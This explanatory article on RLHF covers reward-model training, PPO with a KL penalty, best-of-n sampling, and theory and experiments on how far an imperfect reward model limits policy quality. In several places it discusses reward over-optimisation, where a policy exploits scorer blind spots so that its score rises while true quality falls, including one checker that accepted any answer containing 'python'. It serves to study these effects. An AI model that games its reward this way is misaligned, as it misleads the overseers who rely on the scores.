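# Reward models as a quality ceiling for PPO, and how their blind spots become targets for reward hacking

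## How a reward model is trained and how PPO optimises against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where people can judge the output but a program can't, such as writing a clear explanation or a fair summary. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The quality the designers want is called the true reward, and the reward model's score, which the algorithm raises, is called the proxy reward. The two agree only as far as the reward model is accurate, and nothing in the basic training loop measures the difference.

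*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games, with people choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pretrained language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to produce summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests, producing InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe most later accounts follow.

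As of 2026, this stage of training uses both learned scorers and automatic checks. A program can sometimes decide whether an answer is right by matching a mathematical result or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such a check returns the same score every time with almost no computation, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation with gaps. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun therefore uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks without a checkable answer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that grades helpfulness and safety against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics add structure, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training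 then depends heavily on the quality of the grader. Even questions with a known answer may be checked by a language model, as in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which uses one with 120 billion parameters for visual questions. PPO also has rivals, some of which skip the separate reward model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still counts PPO as an important baseline.

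### Demonstrations and comparisons

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y for every prompt x. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy.

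Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained on them with ordinary next-token prediction. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied answers to some 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the fine-tuned model, and researchers measure how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, π_ref.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and for something like tone there may be no single right answer to copy. Comparing two answers is easier than writing one or grading each. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over about 33,000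 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so one person's choice is only noisy evidence about quality.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, handles this by predicting probabilities. Each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

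P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The network that produces r is usually a language model with its final layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

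loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the labeller chose and y_l the one that the labeller rejected. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The force with which a pair pushes the two scores apart equals the probability that the network had given to the opposite choice, so pairs in the right order by a wide margin hardly change it, and badly misordered pairs change it most.

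The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human demonstrations average 0. The loss also covers only answers that somebody compared, so the score for any other answer is an extrapolation.

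Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons for their main writing-style models and up to 60,000 for summarisation, and then ran PPO on two million generated answers. Human labellers could not have scored that many, which is why PPO needs a reward model. Nearly all the scores in training therefore go to answers that no person has read.

### One PPO update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for control problems such as simulated walking. It improves a policy in many small rounds. Applied to a language model, a round runs like this:

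1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024.
2. The reward model returns one number for each complete answer. Half-finished answers get no score.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, the score that the policy could have expected on that prompt. A further network, the value function, predicts this expected score. The difference between the actual and the expected score is the advantage.
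4. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, within limits.

The baseline is needed because the same score can be good on one prompt and bad on another. A score of 1.5 is good if the policy usually gets 0.5 on that prompt, but bad if it usually gets 2.5. The value function updates its prediction after each token, so each token gets its own advantage even though the reward model scores only the finished answer. In both the summarisation work and InstructGPT, the value function started as a copy of the reward model.

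The limits in step 4 are what distinguish PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy being adjusted, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. At the start of the round ρ is 1. With  for the advantage, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two ends of the interval and ε is a small constant, typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Making it more probable raises the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, and the incentive to go further disappears. For a token with a negative advantage the same happens at 0.8. The minimum matters when a step has gone the wrong way. If the probability of a good token has dropped to 0.7 of its old value, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the objective still pulls the token back up.

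Clipping lets PPO take several passes over the same batch without ruining the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not how much it changes in total, because PPO measures ρ against the policy that generated the latest batch. The updated policy then generates the next batch, so changes compound. A token whose probability grows by 20% a round becomes about a thousand times more probable in 38 rounds.

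### The KL penalty and its ideal solution

A separate term restrains the distance. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If a policy always gave one particular answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Researchers watch this figure during training, and Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that a very large value can be a sign of a bug.

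The full objective subtracts a multiple λ of the divergence from the average score:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In practice, the penalty is subtracted from the reward. Each sampled answer receives r(x, y) − λ·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which PPO treats like any other score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only style.

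A smaller λ lets the policy move much further from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues trained from the same starting model with the same reward model, setting λ to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the resulting policies were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the reference. At 3.8 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 45 times as probable as it was before training, and at 19.0 nats it is nearly 180 million times as probable.

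This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score. To see why, substitute π* into the objective: for a given prompt it becomes λ·log Z(x) − λ·KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when π equals π*.

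An invented prompt with three possible answers shows the effect:

| | Score | Reference policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Answer B | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% | 1% |
| Answer C | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% | 99% |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.21 | 4.51 |

Answer C is rare at first, but under a weak penalty the policy ends up producing almost nothing else. This happens whether or not C deserves its score. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the reference policy would stay at zero, but this excludes very little because language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

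PPO only approximates the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in a small experiment with a known reward, where they could estimate the ideal policy by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of the ideal, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a reward model without training the policy. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Experimenters like it because it has no learning rate or penalty to tune. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer is kept. Each answer delivered requires the computation of n answers.

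Keeping the winner changes the distribution of answers, and that change has a KL divergence of its own. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 512 it gives 5.2, and reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples per prompt. The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For one random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u there is −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This depends only on n, so an excellent reward model and a useless one give the same divergence.

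For years papers treated the formula for best-of-n's divergence from the reference policy as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence. The derivation assumes that no two of the n sampled answers are identical. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long answers, each of which is improbable, the error is small unless n is enormous. Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the reward model's own ranking, the best of n answers beats a single fresh answer from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94%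 for n = 16.

KL divergence from the starting policy is not directly comparable between PPO and best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward model score, human labellers rated their outputs about equally, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point in KL.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Finding out whether a higher score means better answers requires measuring true reward, which ordinarily means paying many people to judge the answers. The effects are often small, and plotting a whole curve requires fresh judgements at many points in many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model.

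The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward model, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human labellers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO or best-of-n to optimise against a proxy alone. Because the gold model could score the results at any stage with some extra computation, they could trace over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls.

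Earlier work also used synthetic labellers. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with one that always chose the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as a mock labeller, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices were enough to train a policy nearly as well as using the classifier's scores directly.

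A gold model's judgements are probably easier for a proxy to learn than human ones, for two reasons. They are always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed in about a quarter of cases, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies trained to imitate it. The gold model also makes errors in predicting what people want, but the experiment counts those errors as correct. The measured gap therefore includes only the proxy's failure to copy the gold model and leaves out the gold model's own errors.

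## In what sense the reward model limits the policy

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge". The argument for a ceiling of this kind has two premises and a conclusion:

1. During this stage of training, information about the quality of answers reaches the policy only through the scores.
2. Where the reward model gives two answers the same score, or ranks them the wrong way round, the scores give no push towards the better one.
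3. So training can improve true reward only along differences that the reward model detects.

PPO uses only the reward model's scores, not the labellers' comparisons themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. PPO can't recover anything the reward model failed to learn from the comparisons, and sampling more answers from the policy doesn't create new human preference data.

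The claim about equal scores follows from the formula for the ideal policy. Divide the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B, and Z(x) cancels:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / λ )

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds between A and B stay the same as before training, however weak the KL penalty is. If the worse answer scores 1 point higher and λ is 0.5, its odds over the better answer increase by a factor of 7.4.

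Near-ties are also a problem because they slow training, even if the reward model ranks answers perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for reward models whose scores vary little among the answers the policy is likely to give. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

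Exact ties are common when the reward is pass or fail. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's value function and compares each answer with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a group in which every answer has the same score produces no update. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) measured the effect on tasks where a program verifier checks the model's code. One reward was pass or fail, and the other also ranked failed attempts by how many of the required proofs they completed. On code generation, the model reached 93.5% with the ranked reward and 71.0% with pass or fail. On repairing annotations, the difference was small, 76.7% against 75.2%.

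### A scorer that detects style but not correctness

Take an invented reward model that gives confident-sounding answers 2 points more than hedged ones and ignores whether they are right. Half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and half sound confident. With λ = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 7.4, so confident answers rise from 50% to 88% of the total. The effect on correctness depends on how the two properties go together in the reference policy:

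| | Correct before training | Correct at λ = 1 | Correct as λ approaches 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style and correctness are independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of correct answers hedge, but only 30% of wrong ones | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 30% of correct answers hedge, but 70% of wrong ones | 50% | 65% | 70% |

Training changes the tone without affecting accuracy when style and correctness are independent. But if correct answers tend to be hedged, as they might on questions with mixed evidence, the policy becomes less accurate, even though the reward model does not penalize answers for being correct. Only 15% of the reference policy's answers are both correct and confident, while 35% are wrong and confident, and training makes both kinds more common at the same rate.

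The last row shows accuracy improving under a reward model that can't detect it. Something like this happens in practice. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models only for confidence, meaning the certainty of their predictions rather than their tone, and their accuracy on mathematics rose because confidence and accuracy were correlated on those problems. The argument's conclusion should therefore allow that training can also improve properties correlated with the ones the reward model detects. In the invented case, accuracy stops rising at 70%, the share of confident answers that were correct at the start, because all confident answers get the same score whether or not they are correct.

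### Three readings of the ceiling

The argument supports the claim that the policy can't gain, through its scores, from distinctions that the reward model misses. It doesn't rule out a policy that does the task better than the raters or the reward model could, because it is only about telling answers apart, not writing them.

A better reward model raises the ceiling, but the argument does not imply that training will bring the policy up to it. In the example with hedged correct answers, the policy finishes well below its starting accuracy, and a policy whose answers all have similar scores may barely change. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved their summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences.

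*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses "ceiling" for a different problem, called objective mismatch. Developers judge the reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the policy by its reward model score, and the finished system by benchmarks and user ratings. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers wrongly assume progress on one of these measures carries over to the others. One example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Better benchmarks would reduce objective mismatch, but they wouldn't help a reward model separate correct answers from wrong ones.

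### Judging can be easier than producing

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it, but finding one can require searching through an enormous number of candidates. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained language models to check such routes, and they learned to check them accurately even though they couldn't generate them.

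A good reward model can improve a mediocre policy by selecting its best answers. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer one time in ten, and the reward model scores excellent answers above the rest. The top-scoring answer out of 16 will be excellent 81% of the time, even if the reward model could never have written one. PPO makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the policy no longer needs 16 attempts.

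The judge can even be the same model as the writer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models wrote several pieces of creative writing, compared every pair, and kept the piece that won most often. The chosen pieces were better than a typical single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Using the model's own judgements as the reward then improved its writing. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) had little success in training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, and the resulting judge did not improve the policy. Its main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters.

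The best-known evidence from RLHF itself is that people preferred summaries written by Stiennon and colleagues' models to the human-written references. Labellers chose the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries over the references 61% of the time. They chose those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model wrote longer summaries, but labellers still preferred them about 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length. They gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references.

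This refutes the idea that RLHF can't go beyond the human examples it starts from. It is weaker evidence that the policy surpassed its raters, because Reddit users, not the raters, wrote the references as short summaries of their own posts. Trained labellers who put effort into the job might have written better ones.

The data processing inequality makes it puzzling that a reward model helps at all. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, training a reward model and then optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. The main assumption is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. In their experiments on the Reddit summaries, however, training a reward model first consistently gave better results. Their preferred explanation is that a good reward function is simpler than a good policy,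 so it can be learned from fewer comparisons, leaving the harder problem of finding high-scoring answers to the optimiser. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy chose among best-of-n samples about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. The explanation remains a hypothesis, but it would account for how the policy can improve on everyone involved without any new information about quality.

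### Abilities already in the reference policy

The premise that information about quality comes only through the scores applies only to what PPO training adds. The policy has already learned a great deal from pretraining and demonstrations. When two answers have equal scores, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them, so a model that usually gets its facts right can continue to do so even if the reward model ignores facts.

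Experiments with random rewards pose a harder problem for the argument. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet one checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, mostly because four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

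The useful information seems to have come from the model and the prompt. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed that too. An earlier explanation was that models had seen the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but did little for a Llama model or harmed it. Such contamination can't be the whole explanation for OLMo-2, because Mao and colleagues generated their problems synthetically.

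So the argument's conclusion is wrong about test results, since accuracy can rise a long way even when the scores are unrelated to correctness. It still holds for what the scores themselves contribute, because rewards assigned by coin toss can't steer a policy towards correct answers. Their effect is also unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of OLMo-2's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. At an earlier checkpoint, rewarding correct answers produced an average gain of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for coin tosses.

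### Random errors average out

A reward model can be more reliable than any single label it learned from. Even if more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, it can learn to rank responses correctly from enough similar comparisons.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, and Stiennon and colleagues saw a modest version of this effect. Single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three labellers agreed on 77%. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been fully independent, the majority would have agreed on 81%, so the labellers probably tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons.

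Errors in the scores themselves can average out too. Suppose that a checker should give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, but accepts a fraction a of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of the correct ones, at random. Then:

average score of a correct answer − average score of a wrong answer = 1 − a − b

As long as this gap is positive, correct answers still receive the higher score on average. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced the average gap to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that, in most settings, results stayed close to those with clean rewards when up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong.

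This tolerance varies a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. Some studies may also have overstated the tolerance. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) built false reference answers from a model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of these were actually correct, and training entirely on false answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points.

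This is consistent with the premise about equal and reversed scores if "score" means the average score. Errors average out only if the policy can't predict where they will fall. In one controlled test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

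The formula for the ideal policy treats every answer separately, but in a real policy all answers depend on the same network parameters. Training the policy to be accurate on prompts where the reward model can detect accuracy may therefore also improve its accuracy on other prompts. The summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries. Without further training, it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries.

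The reward model can also generalise beyond its labels, which raises the ceiling itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its training data. They first trained a small supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger student on the supervisor's labels and, for comparison, another copy of the larger model on the correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

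gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

In a hypothetical example where the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were weakest in the setting most relevant to RLHF. On the data used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy against it.

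The student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the supervisor is trying to label. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes the student as inheriting the errors it can represent and possibly filtering out the rest. If the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn, the student will learn them. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had copied some mistakes. With unlimited data, plain training on the labels should end in perfect imitation and no gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from formal bounds, in which the main limits are the supervisor's quality and excessive training on its labels. One remedy is to discard doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal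 states to predict which labels are correct and trains the student only on those. The student does almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

A student's gains over its supervisor are less dependable on unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often performs worse than its supervisors on such data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their pretrained state usually helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a second helpfulness dataset.

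PPO produces unfamiliar data of this kind because it moves the policy away from the answers that labellers compared. A reward model that outperforms its labellers on held-out pairs may not do so on the answers it scores late in training. The problem can appear even before PPO begins. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model with good results on standard tests disagreed with human judges on about 40% of pairs written by two policies.

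## Mathematical limits on the gain in true quality

The argument for a ceiling does not establish how high it is. The true reward a policy can gain from an imperfect reward model depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Under different assumptions about that distribution, the result ranges from steady improvement in true reward to collapse.

### Independent noise

The simplest assumption treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus random noise:

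S = V + X

V is the true reward of an answer from the reference policy, X is the reward model's error, and S is the resulting score. V and X are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. With everything measured from its average:

average of V among answers with score s = s · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

A high score can come from a good answer or from an error that happens to raise the score. The formula attributes part of the score to quality and part to error, in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues use it to describe one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

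The correlation between score and true reward is ρ = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_X²). Dividing both sides of the formula by σ_V turns it into a simple rule:

gain in V, in standard deviations of V = ρ × gain in S, in standard deviations of S

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. For best-of-n sampling this gives the following gains, all in standard deviations of true reward:

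| Correlation ρ | Score gain, best of 16 | True gain, best of 16 | True gain, best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 1.62 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between the score and the true reward, the score rises four times as much as the true reward. Sampling more answers can make up for a poor scorer, but at that correlation it takes nearly 3,000 draws to match the gain from 16 draws with a perfect scorer.

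In this model, as long as ρ is positive, every increase in the score brings some increase in true reward, though a smaller one than the score indicates. Gao and colleagues did observe declines in true reward, so they conclude that either the noise in their reward models was of a different kind or something other than noise caused the declines.

### A limit from the KL budget and the number of comparisons

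Distance from the reference policy also limits the gain. Shifting a normal distribution by s standard deviations, without changing its width, produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. A shift with a KL divergence of K nats therefore raises the score by √(2K) standard deviations and true reward by ρ√(2K). Best-of-16 comes close to this limit, raising the score by 1.77 standard deviations when its KL divergence of 1.84 nats would allow 1.92. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that no algorithm can raise a reward by more than σ√(2K) if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

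That result takes the reward model as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution, with average μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer admissible with probability p, which stands for how much the answers relevant to different prompts overlap. Whoever picks the M pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. The reference policy chooses among admissible answers without knowing their rewards, and the trained policy can use all the labels. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

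gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain once using K and once using M.

For K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus log(average of e^f under the reference policy). Take f = t·(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses blindly, so under it R is just a normal draw, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

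gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

For M, the proof counts answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so every other answer is worth μ on average. The proof then gives the policy more help than labels ever could: it reveals the exact rewards of the admissible compared answers and lets the policy take the best one, or an average answer if they are all below average. Let Z be the gain from this choice. The quantity e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R_i − μ)) over those answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Since t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ),

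gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose that p is 1% and there are 10,000 comparisons. At most 200 admissible answers on average then appear in a comparison, log 201 is 5.3, and the gain cannot exceed 3.26σ. Any KL budget above 5.3 nats leaves the limit where it is. The table gives the limit in units of σ for other cases with the same p:

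| Comparisons M | K = 2 nats | K = 5 nats | K = 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 4.45 |

More data doesn't help a policy that has to stay within 2 nats. When the limit is large, each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is roughly attainable. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, they determine that set's full ranking. As K and p√(2M) grow, the achievable gain approaches at least σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels don't change this in the long run, because the share of comparisons an answer wins becomes a reliable measure of its rank. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number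 of comparisons.

The theorem does not predict that true reward falls once the budget is too large, although Aouad and colleagues warn of over-optimisation beyond that point. The proxy in their construction scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels, so the average score of any policy equals its average true reward. Optimising harder against this proxy can therefore be wasteful but not harmful. A decline requires a reward model with errors that this ideal one doesn't have.

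### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with M using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on 600 to 300,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, and they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, up to 1,000. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

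They then fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. So the returns to data diminish steeply, as predicted. The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because log M alone accounted for 99.0%. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over this range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin.

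In another set of runs, the labels were random choices weighted by the gap in gold scores, so 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The fits remained good, at about 95% to 96%, although log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

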